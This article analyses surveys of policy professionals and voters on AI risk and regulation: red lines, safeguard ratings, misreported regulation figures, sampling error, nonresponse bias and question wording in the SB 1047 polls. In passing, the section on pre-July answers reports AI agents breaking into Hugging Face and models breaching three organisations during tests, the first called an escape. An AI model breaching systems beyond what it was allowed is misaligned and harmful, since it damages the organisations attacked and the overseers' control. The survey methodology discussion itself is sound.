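Respondents were more wary of AI systems that are both general-purpose and highly autonomous, the kind closest to the AGI that leading companies are trying to build. Only 10 percent would give these systems priority, while 28 percent preferred autonomous systems with a narrow purpose, 28 percent general systems with little autonomy, and 22 percent narrow systems with little autonomy.

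### Red lines

Respondents agreed much more about what AI should never do. They chose from a list of red lines that might prevent escalation or large-scale harm.

| Proposed red line | Support |
|---|---|
| Humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons | 96% |
| AI must not autonomously control NC3 | 89% |
| AI must not autonomously start military action that could escalate a conflict between states | 70% |
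| No autonomous cyber operations | 67% |
| No autonomous operational escalation | 65% |
| No lethal autonomy without human authorisation | 56% |
| No AI in mass surveillance | 52% |

Shanahan and Reiner point out that US policy already keeps AI out of nuclear launch decisions, so this red line, the most popular one, would change the least. The limits on weapons, cyber operations and surveillance would constrain the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies more, but between a third and a half of respondents did not choose them.

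Respondents who left out a red line did not necessarily oppose it; they may have thought the wording too vague or wanted exceptions. Everyone saw the options in the same order, and people tend to pick items near the top of a list, so small differences, such as 67 versus 65 percent, mean little.

Sixty-one percent wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, while 10 percent opposed them and 17 percent were uncertain. Most of the 14 people who chose "Other" supported agreements with reservations, such as doubts that anyone could enforce them or a preference for non-binding norms first.

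### Which safeguards work

Respondents rated several ways to reduce catastrophic risk on a scale from 1 (not effective) to 5 (highly effective). They rated testing and evaluating models highest, followed by technical safeguards. Most also rated monitoring and emergency preparedness highly.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues give two sets of percentages for these ratings. In their summary, 79 percent have confidence in testing and 74 percent in technical safeguards. In the detailed finding, 74 percent chose 4 or 5 for testing and 69 percent did so for technical safeguards. Testing ranks higher in both sets. The percentages would agree if the summary left out "unsure" answers and about 6 or 7 percent of respondents were unsure, but nothing in the report confirms this.

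Respondents expressed confidence in testing, but many complained in their written answers that government agencies have no independent way to evaluate the most advanced models and must trust what companies tell them. They were probably rating how well good testing would work, rather than the testing that exists.

International coordination came last, with 44 percent. Yet respondents worried more about the lack of international norms for military AI than about any other diplomatic risk, and most wanted arms control. Someone can strongly favor a treaty and still doubt that China or Russia would comply.

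The result for lack of norms may contain an error. More than a third of respondents gave it the highest rating, "extremely concerned", while nobody gave that rating to any other diplomatic risk. About a hundred people rated several risks, so this pattern is strange enough to suggest a fault in how the survey displayed or recorded the scale.

### Did 93 percent want mandatory regulation?

The survey's strongest figures in favour of regulation come from the cybersecurity questions, where 42 people chose the approach they thought would work best against AI cyber risks.

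| Most effective approach | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Federal minimum rules plus rules for each sector | 36% | 15 |
| Standards for each sector | 31% | 13 |
| Mandatory federal requirements across all sectors | 26% | 11 |

Together these make 39 of 42 people, or 93 percent. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues accurately describe them as favouring some form of regulatory standard. The Institute for Security and Technology, however, wrote in its press release that 93 percent favoured "mandatory regulations" and claimed a strong consensus that mandatory regulation is necessary.

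Only the 11 people in the last row chose an option that the report describes as mandatory. Federal minimum rules would probably also be binding, and including them would raise the total to 26 people, or 62 percent. Standards for each sector could be binding or voluntary, and the 13 people who chose them may not all have had the same kind in mind. The question covered only cyber risks, so the answers are limited evidence of views on regulating AI models in general.

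News coverage often omitted that the cybersecurity group had 42 respondents. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *85% экспертов по нацбезопасности требуют надзора за ИИ до развёртывания моделей* (2026), applied the group's 93 percent figure to all respondents. Its headline says that 85 percent of national security experts demand oversight of AI before companies deploy their models, but that figure also comes from the cybersecurity group. The headline also misstates the policy. About 36 people in the group wanted oversight to come before systems reach certain capabilities, and a model can reach a dangerous capability in a laboratory long before deployment.

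Cybersecurity Dive reported how the respondents split over the three approaches, which gives a fairer picture than the total. But it too attributed the answers to the survey's experts in general, and it left out the probabilities of catastrophe. The article was mostly about slow responses to AI threats and the government's dependence on industry, so readers may have thought the survey was about cybersecurity.

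### Answers from before the July incidents

The survey closed on 15 July 2026, just before the public learned that OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. In the press release, Tkeshelashvili says that the recent incidents "all happened after the survey closed" and would surely have influenced the results.

The incidents became public after the survey closed, but some had already happened. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) covers an attack from 11 to 13 July, during the survey's last week. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations in tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). These incidents could have affected the survey's answers only if some respondents had inside knowledge.

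Tkeshelashvili is probably right that the same people would give higher estimates now, at least for loss of control. The incidents' effect on estimates of catastrophe is harder to guess, because nobody died. The incidents could even have reassured a respondent who had expected the first escape to do far more damage.

Events during the survey may have affected answers too. IST sent out the questionnaire shortly after Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos, a model it withheld from general release, and Anthropic launched Mythos 5 on 9 June, while the survey was open. People who responded in July had therefore seen more developments than those who responded in early May. Several respondents wrote that their timelines had shortened in recent months.

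### Has anyone else asked for probabilities?

Other surveys of policy professionals ask related questions but don't ask for a probability of catastrophe. In 2021 Clifford Chance asked respondents to rate the impact of existential risk, and in 2022 and 2023 Hatz and colleagues asked local officials whether AI would make a great power war more likely. *AI’s national‑security risks are falling through the gaps*, in The Strategist, describes a survey in which between 78 and 93 percent of experts called the Australian government's measures against AI risks inadequate. An expert could hold that view whether she thought the chance of disaster was 1 percent or 50 percent.

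A study led by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked 272 experts from 37 countries, including policy advisers and people from government, to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. Using the Delphi method, the experts answered anonymously, read one another's reasoning and then revised their answers. After three rounds in late 2025, they judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030.

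These estimates look far higher than those in the IST survey, despite covering a much shorter period, but the MIT study used a lower threshold for catastrophe. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports that the study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. A cyberattack that killed nobody would count if it cost more than $100 billion. The study's risks also included inequality and unemployment, which could easily cause losses on that scale.

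According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the experts put the chance of catastrophe above 5 percent for all 24 risks, and above 10 percent for five of them, even if governments and companies took practical precautions. IDM notes that many risk management frameworks treat a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. The published estimates pool the whole panel, so it is unclear whether the policy advisers were more or less worried than the AI researchers.

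The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran its own survey while IST was collecting answers, but it questioned AI experts, skilled forecasters and the public rather than policy professionals as a group. FRI's definition of a global catastrophe, given in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, requires the deaths of more than 10 percent of humanity, roughly 80 times as many deaths as IST's definition requires.

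## Who answers these surveys, and how much does that change the result?

In the surveys of legislators, chance alone could change a result by 8 to 13 percentage points, while correcting for respondents' party mix changes most results by less than five. The legislators who never replied could change a result much more, since they outnumber respondents 56 to one in the largest of these surveys.

### Chance error in a small legislature

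Pollsters usually calculate a margin of error as if the population were unlimited. In a small legislature this overstates the chance error, because a surveyor who has already questioned a sixth of the members has fewer left to be wrong about. The corrected formula is:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n) × √((N − n) / (N − 1))

Here p is the share of respondents who gave a particular answer, n is the number of respondents and N is the population size. With the factor 1.96, about 95 in every 100 random samples would give a result within the margin of error of the true figure.

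For the 108 MPs whom YouGov polled in 2023, the uncorrected margin of error on an evenly split question is 9.4 points. The finite population correction is √(542/649), or 0.91, which reduces the margin to 8.6 points. The correction is larger for the 40 members of Ohio's 132-seat legislature who answered in March 2026, reducing their margin from 15.5 points to 13.

Jacobson and colleagues received answers from 129 state legislative offices, under 2 percent of those invited. Because that share is so small, the finite population correction hardly affects the margin of error, which is about 8.6 points. The margin depends much more on the number of respondents than on the share of the population they represent.

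The margin of error is smaller when nearly everyone agrees. Only 6 percent of MPs, give or take about 4 points, believed that existing regulators had the skills to regulate AI, so even allowing for chance, confidence was not widespread. In Ohio, 18 of the 40 respondents (45 percent) wanted the federal government to regulate AI, but the true figure could be anywhere from 32 to 58 percent.

Some questions also have fewer respondents than the poll as a whole. Axios reported that 39 percent of the Ohio respondents were undecided about pupils using AI for schoolwork. That figure is impossible with 40 answers, since 15 people would be 37.5 percent and 16 would be 40 percent. At least two members probably skipped the question. In the state legislator survey, 38 of the 129 offices left at least one of the twelve main questions blank.

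All of these margins assume a random sample. The 129 offices selected themselves, so their true error could be much larger than 8.6 points.

### Correcting the party mix

The state legislator sample was 33 percent Democratic and 65 percent Republican, while the full list was 45 percent Democratic and 54 percent Republican. Weighting can correct this imbalance by counting each Democrat as about 1.36 respondents (45 divided by 33) and each Republican as about 0.83 (54 divided by 65).

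Formal regulation was supported by 67 percent of Democrats and 38 percent of Republicans. Leaving out the few independents, overall support is about 48 percent with the sample's party mix and about 51 percent with the true party mix. The next table repeats the calculation for other answers.

| Answer | With the sample's party mix | With the true party mix |
|---|---|---|
| Social and ethical risks are a major concern | 72% | 73% |
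| Supports privacy legislation | 64% | 65% |
| Governments should formally regulate AI | 48% | 51% |
| Risks of autonomous weapons outweigh the benefits | 41% | 45% |
| Risks of AI that predicts crime outweigh the benefits | 29% | 33% |

The sample has too many Republicans, and correcting for this changes the results more when the parties are further apart. The true share of Democrats is about 12 points higher than in the sample. On formal regulation, where the parties differ by 29 points, the correction therefore moves the total by roughly 3.5 points (12 percent of 29). It hardly matters on questions where the parties nearly agree.

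Reweighting raises support for formal regulation from a minority to a bare majority, but neither figure is clearly different from half. The margin of error grows slightly, to about 9 points, because the weighted result relies more heavily on roughly 43 Democrats. The survey therefore doesn't show whether most state legislators want formal regulation.

The sample also differed from the full list in smaller ways. Respondents had served for 5.5 years on average, compared with 6.1 for all legislators. Their legislatures were slightly less professional, averaging 0.20 compared with 0.22 on the Squire Index, which combines members' pay, session length and staff numbers. Weighting could correct these differences too, but it could not make up for the lack of any respondents from California and Texas.

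### What the answers prove on their own

Weighting by party assumes that the Democrats who answered think like the Democrats who did not, and likewise for Republicans. Without any such assumption about nonrespondents, the survey supports very few conclusions.

Sixty-five percent of the 129 respondents, or about 84 people, wanted to start regulating AI now. True support among all 7,355 people could range from about 1 percent (84 people), if all 7,226 who did not respond disagreed, to about 99 percent (7,310 people), if they all agreed. Both extremes are implausible, but the survey data alone cannot rule them out.

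| Result | Range if the sample were random | Range with no assumption |
|---|---|---|
| State legislators: start regulating AI now, 65% | 57–73% | 1–99% |
| MPs: put safety first, 60% | 52–68% | 10–93% |
| Ohio legislators: federal government should regulate AI, 45% | 32–58% | 14–83% |

The width of the range in the last column is the share of the legislature that did not answer. Agreement from 65 percent of respondents would prove that a majority of all members agreed only if more than 77 percent of members had responded.

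Some surveys of politicians have had response rates near or above 90 percent. López (2022), in *The effect of sampling mode on response rate and bias*, reports that the political scientist James Robinson chose 100 offices in the US Congress at random in 1959, and 90 of them had taken part by the end of the term. Walgrave and Joly (2017), in *Surveying individual political elites*, cite surveys from the mid-1990s that 97 percent of members of parliament answered in Sweden and 88 percent in Norway. At the Swedish rate, if 65 percent of respondents supported a policy, support among all members would be between 63 and 66 percent, whatever the nonrespondents thought. Walgrave and Joly think such response rates are almost impossible in Western countries today.

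### Which assumptions narrow the range

The strongest assumption is that legislators' views had nothing to do with whether they answered, which makes the sample as good as random. A weaker assumption is that this holds within each party, which justifies the weighting by party. A surveyor can also assume a limit on how much respondents and nonrespondents differ. If their levels of support were within 10 points of each other, true support was between about 55 and 75 percent, before adding chance error.

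The majority would disappear if support for starting to regulate were about 15 points lower among nonrespondents than among respondents. A gap that large is quite possible. The share of Republicans was 11 points higher in the sample than on the full list, and the sample may also differ on traits that Jacobson and colleagues couldn't check.

Some evidence from other surveys is reassuring. Walgrave and Joly found that a party's left–right position did not significantly affect whether its politicians took part. *What Low Response Rates Mean for Telephone Surveys* found that low response rates had caused only limited bias in American telephone polls, though some weaknesses remained. But those polls sampled the general public, and pollsters know far more about the public's age, education and voting than anyone knows about legislators' views on AI.

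A better check is to pursue people who did not answer at first. *Generalizing toward Nonrespondents* describes studies of the public that first recruited "eager" respondents and then used much more aggressive methods to recruit "reluctant" ones. The survey experiments had similar effects in both groups.

This result concerns the size of an effect, not how many people hold a view. An experiment compares randomly chosen halves of the same sample, so a bias that raises support equally in both halves cancels out. Such effects may also carry over between very different groups. *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer* (Guntermann and Lenz, 2022) reports Kertzer's finding that only 19 of 162 estimates of experimental effects differed significantly between political elites and ordinary citizens. But the AI surveys mostly report how many people hold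 a view, and a bias in who answers directly changes that number.

A surveyor could test legislators in the same way by drawing about 200 names at random and following up by phone and in person until most had answered. Enough effort can produce a high response rate. Fulton's *Organizations and Survey Research* describes a national study of organisations that reached 94 percent, when the average for published studies of that kind was 34 percent. At 94 percent, the missing people could change the result by at most 6 points, however they would have answered. A sample of 200 would have a margin of error of about 7 points, but it would be a better guide to state legislators' views than another email to all 7,355.

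*How Responsive Are Political Elites?* cites two studies in which state legislators replied to about 30 and 40 percent of emails from Latino constituents. The 2 percent response rate to the AI survey is therefore probably due more to how little legislators gain from answering researchers than to a failure to read the invitation.

### When people interested in AI are more likely to answer

Jacobson and colleagues emailed legislators an invitation to take a survey on state AI policy and offered them a report of the results. The survey and the report would appeal most to legislators who already cared about AI. The emails also followed up on an earlier experiment on how state legislators engage with AI policy, so some recipients may have heard from the researchers before.

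A made-up example shows how much uneven response rates could change the result. Suppose one legislator in ten follows AI closely, and 80 percent of that group want to start regulating now, compared with 50 percent of the rest. True support is then 53 percent. If those who follow AI closely are five times as likely to answer, they make up 36 percent of the sample, and measured support is 61 percent. If they are ten times as likely, they make up just over half of the sample, and measured support is 66 percent.

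That is almost exactly what the real survey found. With a response rate of about 2 percent, this would happen if about 9 percent of the interested legislators and 1 percent of the others answered, which is plausible. The real figure was not necessarily 53 percent, since interest in AI may have had little to do with support for regulation. The survey could also have understated support if many of the interested legislators were enthusiasts who feared that rules would slow innovation.

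Polls of the public show a similar pattern. The researcher Amnon Cavari told the Niskanen Center, a US think tank, that samples had increasingly overrepresented politically engaged people as response rates in non-academic polling fell to about 6 to 8 percent. He found that this made the public look more polarised on some issues than it was. Although all legislators are politically engaged, few worked on AI policy in 2021.

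Jacobson and colleagues could use data they already have to partly check whether legislators interested in AI were more likely to answer. They asked respondents how much they had heard about AI, and whether they had sponsored an AI bill or sat on a committee or task force that dealt with AI. State records show who sponsored each bill. If 3 percent of all legislators had sponsored an AI bill but 12 percent of respondents had, interested members would clearly be overrepresented, and the researchers could give their answers less weight.

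Surveyors can avoid much of the problem by asking about AI in a poll that covers many subjects, as *The Canvass* does.

### Powerful politicians answer less often

Walgrave and Joly sought interviews with 811 politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel in 2015, and 395 took part. The response rate was 66 percent in Belgium, 39 percent in Israel and 27 percent in Canada. To get these responses, the researchers sent personal letters and, in Belgium, called as many as seven times.

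Current and former party leaders, ministers and other top politicians had a predicted 24 percent chance of taking part, compared with 45 percent for everyone else. Members of large parties and politicians with a strong personal vote were also less likely to participate. Members of regional parliaments were more willing to take part than members of national ones. *The State of Surveying Legislators* (2003), a review of 73 articles, likewise describes American state legislators as more accessible than members of Congress, which may help explain why state legislators appear in AI surveys more often.

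The shortage of leaders among respondents would usually have little effect on the percentages. Suppose a tenth of a legislature's members are leaders, and support for regulation is 20 points lower among them than among the rest. At the participation rates that Walgrave and Joly found, leaders would make up about 6 percent of the sample, and the survey would overstate support by about one point. But leaders often decide which bills reach a vote, so a survey that accurately represents a legislature's members could still provide almost no information about the people who will decide whether an AI bill passes.

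Surveyors can make participation easier for senior people. Duck of Minerva's *Elite Experiments* (2021) reports that elites were more willing to take part when they felt safe, for instance because researchers promised anonymity, and when they understood what they would gain.

### When staff answer for their bosses

Staff affect these surveys even when they don't fill them in, because they often decide which invitations reach the politician. In Belgium, where many politicians' mobile numbers were public, 19 of the 413 politicians refused the interview themselves, while staff refused for 53. In Canada and Israel, Walgrave and Joly could rarely speak to the politicians.

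Their interviewers brought a laptop and stayed in the room, so they knew the politician was the one answering. Online surveys lack this check. López warns that postal surveys' response rates may be inflated because researchers cannot control who fills in the form.

If aides answered for a quarter of the 129 state offices, and were 20 points more likely than their bosses to favour formal regulation, the total in favour would be 5 points too high, which is more than the correction for party. The direction of the error is a guess, since aides could also be more cautious than the legislators they work for. Jacobson and colleagues took each office's party from administrative records, so an aide's own opinion would count as that of a Democratic or Republican legislator.

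The questionnaire asked for each respondent's position, so the researchers could have compared members with staff, but they published no such comparison.

### Samples from a network, and the case for using them

The Institute for Security and Technology found its 111 national security specialists through professional contacts and those contacts' suggestions. Nobody has a list of the whole group the specialists are meant to represent, so it isn't possible to calculate the small-population correction or a worst-case range for that group.

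The institute invited 350 people, and 111 responded. About 97 of the respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of losing control of AI within ten years. Among everyone invited, the share who held that view could be anywhere from 28 percent, if none of the 239 nonrespondents did, to 96 percent, if all of them did. That range is narrower than the one for state legislators, but it doesn't cover officials whom the institute's contacts don't know.

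Because respondents were recruited through acquaintances, the 111 answers may also contain less information than 111 independent ones would. Colleagues read the same reports and influence one another. If the respondents came in groups of five acquaintances whose answers had a correlation of 0.2, the sample would be equivalent to only about 62 independent answers (111 divided by 1.8). Even if the groups were selected at random, the margin of error would rise from about 9 percentage points to more than 12.

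The main argument for convenience samples is that they reach people a random sample would miss, such as the few officials who know both AI and nuclear command. Politicians may also respond faster to someone they have heard of. In Belgium, politicians gave a final answer after fewer attempts in the Dutch-speaking part, where the professor leading the study made the calls himself, than in the French-speaking part, where a younger researcher made most of the calls. Walgrave and Joly think the professor's name and authority may have helped, though they do not rule out a cultural difference.

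López also points out that researchers may want to reach the particular people who took part in a decision, to learn how it was made. A random sample would be wasteful for that purpose. Interviews with six officials who wrote a policy on AI weapons could explain it better than a survey of 600 officials who had no part in writing it.

Hand-picked samples may not differ much from random ones. López compared 282 samples of politicians, business leaders and other elites, and found no clear difference in response rates between random and non-random samples once he allowed for how researchers had run each survey. In simulations with data from seven Latin American countries, both methods gave similar results for the politicians' sex and ideology, although the non-random samples overstated their average age by about 2.5 years.

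This evidence supports convenience samples less than it seems to. López had no outside measure of the politicians' true ideology, so if left-wing members had refused both kinds of survey, both would have been wrong by the same amount. He left out state legislators, and only two of the random samples used postal or online questionnaires. Those two were of rich Americans and business leaders, and had response rates of 7 and 16 percent. He also counted surveys that invite everyone on a list, such as Jacobson and colleagues' survey, as non-random.

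López recommends random sampling wherever a list exists, combined with methods that encourage elites to take part, such as face-to-face interviews. He cites *Conducting quantitative studies with the participation of political elites* (Vis and Stolwijk, 2020) on encouraging participation. He also describes how to build a list where none exists, by identifying the most influential organisations, then their senior positions, and then the people who hold them. For AI and national security, this could mean listing every senior post with responsibility for AI in the Pentagon, the State Department and the intelligence agencies, and inviting the people who hold a random selection of those posts. The institute could still use its contacts to persuade these people to answer, but would no longer rely on them to choose whom to ask.

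## How much does the wording of a question change the answer?

Wording can change a result far more than chance or an unbalanced sample usually does. In August 2024, two polls less than a week apart put California voters' support for the same AI bill at 65 percent and 28 percent. Estimates of very unlikely events can change even more. When the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) changed the way members of the public answered, their median estimate of the chance that AI would wipe out humanity fell from 2 percent to 1 in 30 million. Nearly all of this evidence comes from the public, and nobody appears to have run the same tests on policy professionals.

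### Two descriptions of one California bill

California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) would have required developers of the largest AI models to make safety plans and test their models. It covered only developers that spent more than $100 million on training (The American Prospect). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 (Brookings, 2024).

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that campaigns for AI regulation, polled voters on the bill several times that summer. The California Chamber of Commerce, a business group, promoted a rival poll that the firm Bold Decision conducted for it. The next table compares the question in AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) with the one in Bold Decision's *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024).

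| | AIPI, July 2024 | Chamber of Commerce, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What the bill would do | Make developers of advanced AI run safety tests, and hold them liable for catastrophic harm if they failed to take precautions | Create a state agency to determine how companies can develop AI, with fines of potentially tens of millions of dollars for small startups that ignore "state bureaucrats" |
| Argument in favour | Powerful AI may help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons | None |
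| Argument against | The bill would harm innovation, create red tape, drive companies away and hit small developers hardest | The bill could drive companies away, along with investment and jobs |
| Result | 59% support, 20% oppose | 28% support, 46% oppose |

The Chamber told The American Prospect that its question came directly from the bill's language. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, called it a "push poll question" about "a made-up bill no one is authoring". The mention of small startups was misleading, since very few of them could spend $100 million training a model.

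AIPI's question was more balanced but still not neutral. It described the bill entirely in terms of safety and precautions, and its summary of the opponents' case included an accusation of fear-mongering, which may have put off some respondents.

### An attempt at neutral wording

After critics objected to the earlier polls, AIPI's director, Daniel Colson, wrote a new questionnaire with Dean Ball, a researcher who was sceptical of regulating AI. According to AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, 62 percent of voters supported SB1047 and 25 percent opposed it. The table below adds an earlier poll from AIPI's *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic’s Proposed Changes*. The last column leaves out people who were neutral or unsure.

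| Poll | Dates in 2024 | Respondents | Support | Oppose | Support among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI | 9 July | 1,000 | 59% | 20% | 75% |
| AIPI | 4–5 August | 1,000 | 65% | 25% | 72% |
| Chamber of Commerce | 9–12 August | 1,005 | 28% | 46% | 38% |
| AIPI with Dean Ball | 13–14 September | 1,018 | 62% | 25% | 71% |

Chance could explain only about six points of the 37-point gap between the two August polls. The Chamber polled likely voters and AIPI polled voters in general, but that difference probably explains little of the rest.

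Support was six points higher in AIPI's August poll than in its July poll, and opposition was five points higher, because the August poll had fewer undecided respondents. Among people who took a side, the share in support did not rise.

Ball's involvement makes the September result the most credible of the four, but the question gave the opponents' case first and the supporters' case last, which may have left the supporters' case fresher in voters' minds. The opponents' case also covered only the concentration of power and harm to open-source AI, so voters did not weigh the fines and job losses that the Chamber had emphasised.

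Support fell when AIPI and Ball gave voters more to consider, and its lead over opposition shrank from 37 points to 15. When asked whose arguments they agreed with, 54 percent of voters chose the supporters' and 28 percent the opponents'. In a further question that named prominent people on each side, the figures were 48 and 33 percent.

Naming people seems to have affected Democrats most. Sixty-eight percent of them supported the bill in the first question, but 50 percent sided with its supporters after reading that critics included two well-known Democrats, Nancy Pelosi and the mayor of San Francisco. Among Republicans, the share fell from 53 to 47 percent. The two questions also differed in other ways, so the names may not account for all the change. Legislators usually know who supports a bill before they vote, so a survey that leaves this out may be a poor guide to their votes.

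Newsom raised a different objection, writing that the bill applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them (Fortune, 2024). Neither the questions in the first table nor the opening question in September mentioned this argument. Voters probably leaned towards the bill, but the polls don't show what they would have thought of his reason for vetoing it.

### Agreeing with a statement

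The rival poll questions about SB 1047 show that wording matters, but they differed in so many ways that it is impossible to say how much each difference contributed. Survey researchers can separate these effects by randomly assigning respondents to different versions of a question. Few AI polls do this, so much of the evidence below comes from comparing similar questions.

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. It could affect answers to a question in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of public opinion in which respondents rated their agreement that "AI requires regulation" from 1 to 7. They also placed AI on a scale from opportunity to risk. Acquiescence cannot affect that answer, because there is no statement to agree with.

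A surveyor can measure acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, by giving half the sample a statement and the other half its opposite. Suppose 80 percent of the first half agree that AI requires regulation, and 35 percent of the second half agree that it does not. The shares add up to 115 percent, so at least 15 percent of people would apparently agree with both.

None of the surveys of policy professionals discussed so far appears to include this test. Among state legislators, 96 percent agreed that AI should be carefully managed, and 65 percent chose to start regulating now. Acquiescence may explain part of the drop, but starting to regulate now is also a stronger position than managing AI carefully.

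Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content, is more likely to inflate a majority than to create one, because most people don't agree with everything. In an AIPI poll of 1,053 people, 24 percent agreed that it didn't matter to them whether AI had generated what they read or watched, and 66 percent disagreed.

Wording also matters less for trends. Local officials rated the same statement about regulating AI in 2022 and 2023, so a tendency to agree with statements would have raised both results and can hardly explain the 18-point rise between them.

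### Forced choices and "don't know"

Forced-choice questions produce large majorities partly because they leave out moderate answers. In the same AIPI poll, 50 percent agreed that it would be good to stop or significantly slow AI progress, 33 percent disagreed and 17 percent were unsure. A few questions later, respondents had to say whether progress should be faster or slower, and 83 percent chose slower.

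Although 83 percent of respondents chose "slower" when the current pace was not an option, only 67 percent had agreed with a significant slowdown or been unsure about it. At least 16 percent must therefore have rejected a significant slowdown and then chosen "slower". Some of them probably wanted a slight slowdown, and others may have been happy with the current pace. A headline saying that 83 percent want to slow AI down would include both groups.

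The Capitol Pulse result that 86 percent of congressional aides preferred federal regulators to private industry has the same weakness.

Leaving out "don't know" can have a similar effect. In AIPI's July survey, 47 percent of Californians wanted their representatives to vote for SB 1047, 15 percent wanted a vote against it, and 38 percent were not sure. The same people then judged whether the bill was too aggressive, just right or not aggressive enough, with no "not sure" option. Sixty percent said "just right", 25 percent "not aggressive enough" and 14 percent "too aggressive".

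The share giving a critical answer hardly changed, from 15 to 14 percent, while 85 percent accepted the bill or wanted it to go further. Many undecided people probably chose "just right" because it was the middle option. An advocate could truthfully report that only 14 percent found the bill too aggressive, although more than a third of the sample had no view on whether it should pass.

Some people choose "don't know" to avoid thinking about the question, but the option is still useful in surveys of policy professionals, many of whom have not formed a view on AI.

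### Benefits without costs

Most people support a policy if they hear only what it is meant to achieve. When AIPI asked in July about the whole bill, with arguments on both sides, 20 percent opposed it. When AIPI asked about requiring safety measures to protect the public, with no argument against them, 5 percent opposed them and 74 percent supported them. About the same share were unsure both times.

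The comparison suggests that hearing objections can turn support into opposition. But it was not an experiment, because the same people answered both questions and the bill did more than require safety measures. The Chamber's question, by contrast, listed several drawbacks and no benefits.

Surveys of policy professionals often ask about a policy and its drawbacks in separate questions. The 2025 copyright poll, for example, asked MPs about fair compensation for authors and, separately, about the harm it might do to AI development. A single question would be more informative, such as whether MPs would still support compensation if it delayed new AI products by a year.

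Smaller changes to a question seem to matter less. In 2023, YouGov used three versions of a question about pausing some AI research, one of which included a short statement of opposition. Support ranged only from 58 to 61 percent. For *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, Elsey and Moss (2023) asked 2,444 American adults a version that left out the claim that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the open letter calling for a pause, and added the view of leaders who disagreed. Fifty-one percent supported the pause and 25 percent opposed it.

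The description of AI may matter more than either argument. Elsey and Moss found that 48 percent of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm, while a Monmouth University poll two months earlier found that 9 percent did. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", but it also offered fewer answer options, so the description may not be the only reason for the difference. The state legislators surveyed in 2021–22 had first read about skin cancer diagnosis and spam filters, which probably made AI sound more useful and less threatening.

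### What came just before the question

An order effect occurs when one question changes the answer to a later one. Just before the question on SB 1047, Rosenblatt's respondents read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years. They then rated how important it was for the state to lead the AI industry, and 80 percent said "very" or "somewhat" important. For those respondents, opposing a bill that might drive AI companies away was consistent with the answer they had just given.

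The Chamber asked everyone the questions in the same order, so its results don't show whether the earlier question lowered support for the bill, or by how much. It could have measured this effect by asking half of its sample about the bill first.

Question order may also have affected the AIPI poll in which 83 percent wanted slower progress. Shortly before answering, respondents had considered whether they were afraid of AI and whether they could trust technology executives, so they, like the Chamber's respondents, had been thinking about one side of the issue.

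### What does "regulation" mean?

"Regulation" covers very different policies. A disclosure rule might require a company to publish its safety test results but let it release the model whatever the results. A licensing rule would prevent the company from releasing the model until a government agency approved it. Two legislators who both say that government should regulate AI may therefore vote against each other's bills.

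Support for SB 1047 in AIPI's July survey varied with the part of the bill respondents were asked about. Seventy percent wanted developers to be liable for catastrophic harm, while 53 percent wanted a new state division to oversee them. Thirteen percent opposed the division and 34 percent were unsure. Similarly, policy professionals in Clifford Chance's 2021 survey were far more likely to support a register of high-risk AI systems than regulation of training data.

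Comparing polls from different organisations is less reliable. Elsey and Moss report that 82 percent of Americans supported government regulation of AI in a 2022 poll, while 55 percent supported an agency like the Food and Drug Administration, which approves new medicines, in a 2023 Monmouth poll. When Elsey and Moss asked a very similar question about such an agency a few months later, 70 percent were in favour. Differences in timing, sampling or answer options can evidently shift a result by 15 points even when the wording barely changes, so the gap between the first two polls does not by itself show that people like regulation in general but dislike licences.

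Questions about who should regulate AI have a similar problem, because respondents must guess whether Congress will act. In Rosenblatt's poll, 51 percent thought AI safety policy was best addressed at the federal level and 25 percent preferred the state level. A month later, AIPI and Ball found that 47 percent wanted California to take the lead if Congress remained inactive, while 34 percent thought only the federal government should act. A voter could prefer a federal law but want a state law until one exists. The published questions to congressional aides and Ohio legislators did not say what Congress would do, so some of those who preferred federal rules may also want state rules in the meantime.

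### Which disaster, and by when?

Answers to questions about risk also depend on the event and the deadline specified. FRI's 2022 forecasting tournament shows how much the event matters. According to *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), experts on various global risks and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) made separate forecasts for human extinction and for a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The forecasts cover all causes, not just AI.

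| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction | 6% | 1% |

Asking about catastrophe instead of extinction roughly triples the experts' estimate and multiplies the superforecasters' by nine. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) set a far lower threshold for catastrophe, and a loss of control need not kill anyone, so people can reasonably give higher estimates for either of these events.

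A longer deadline gives every disaster more time to happen. If the chance of a catastrophe is the same every year, the chance over several years is:

chance over T years = 1 − (1 − r)^T

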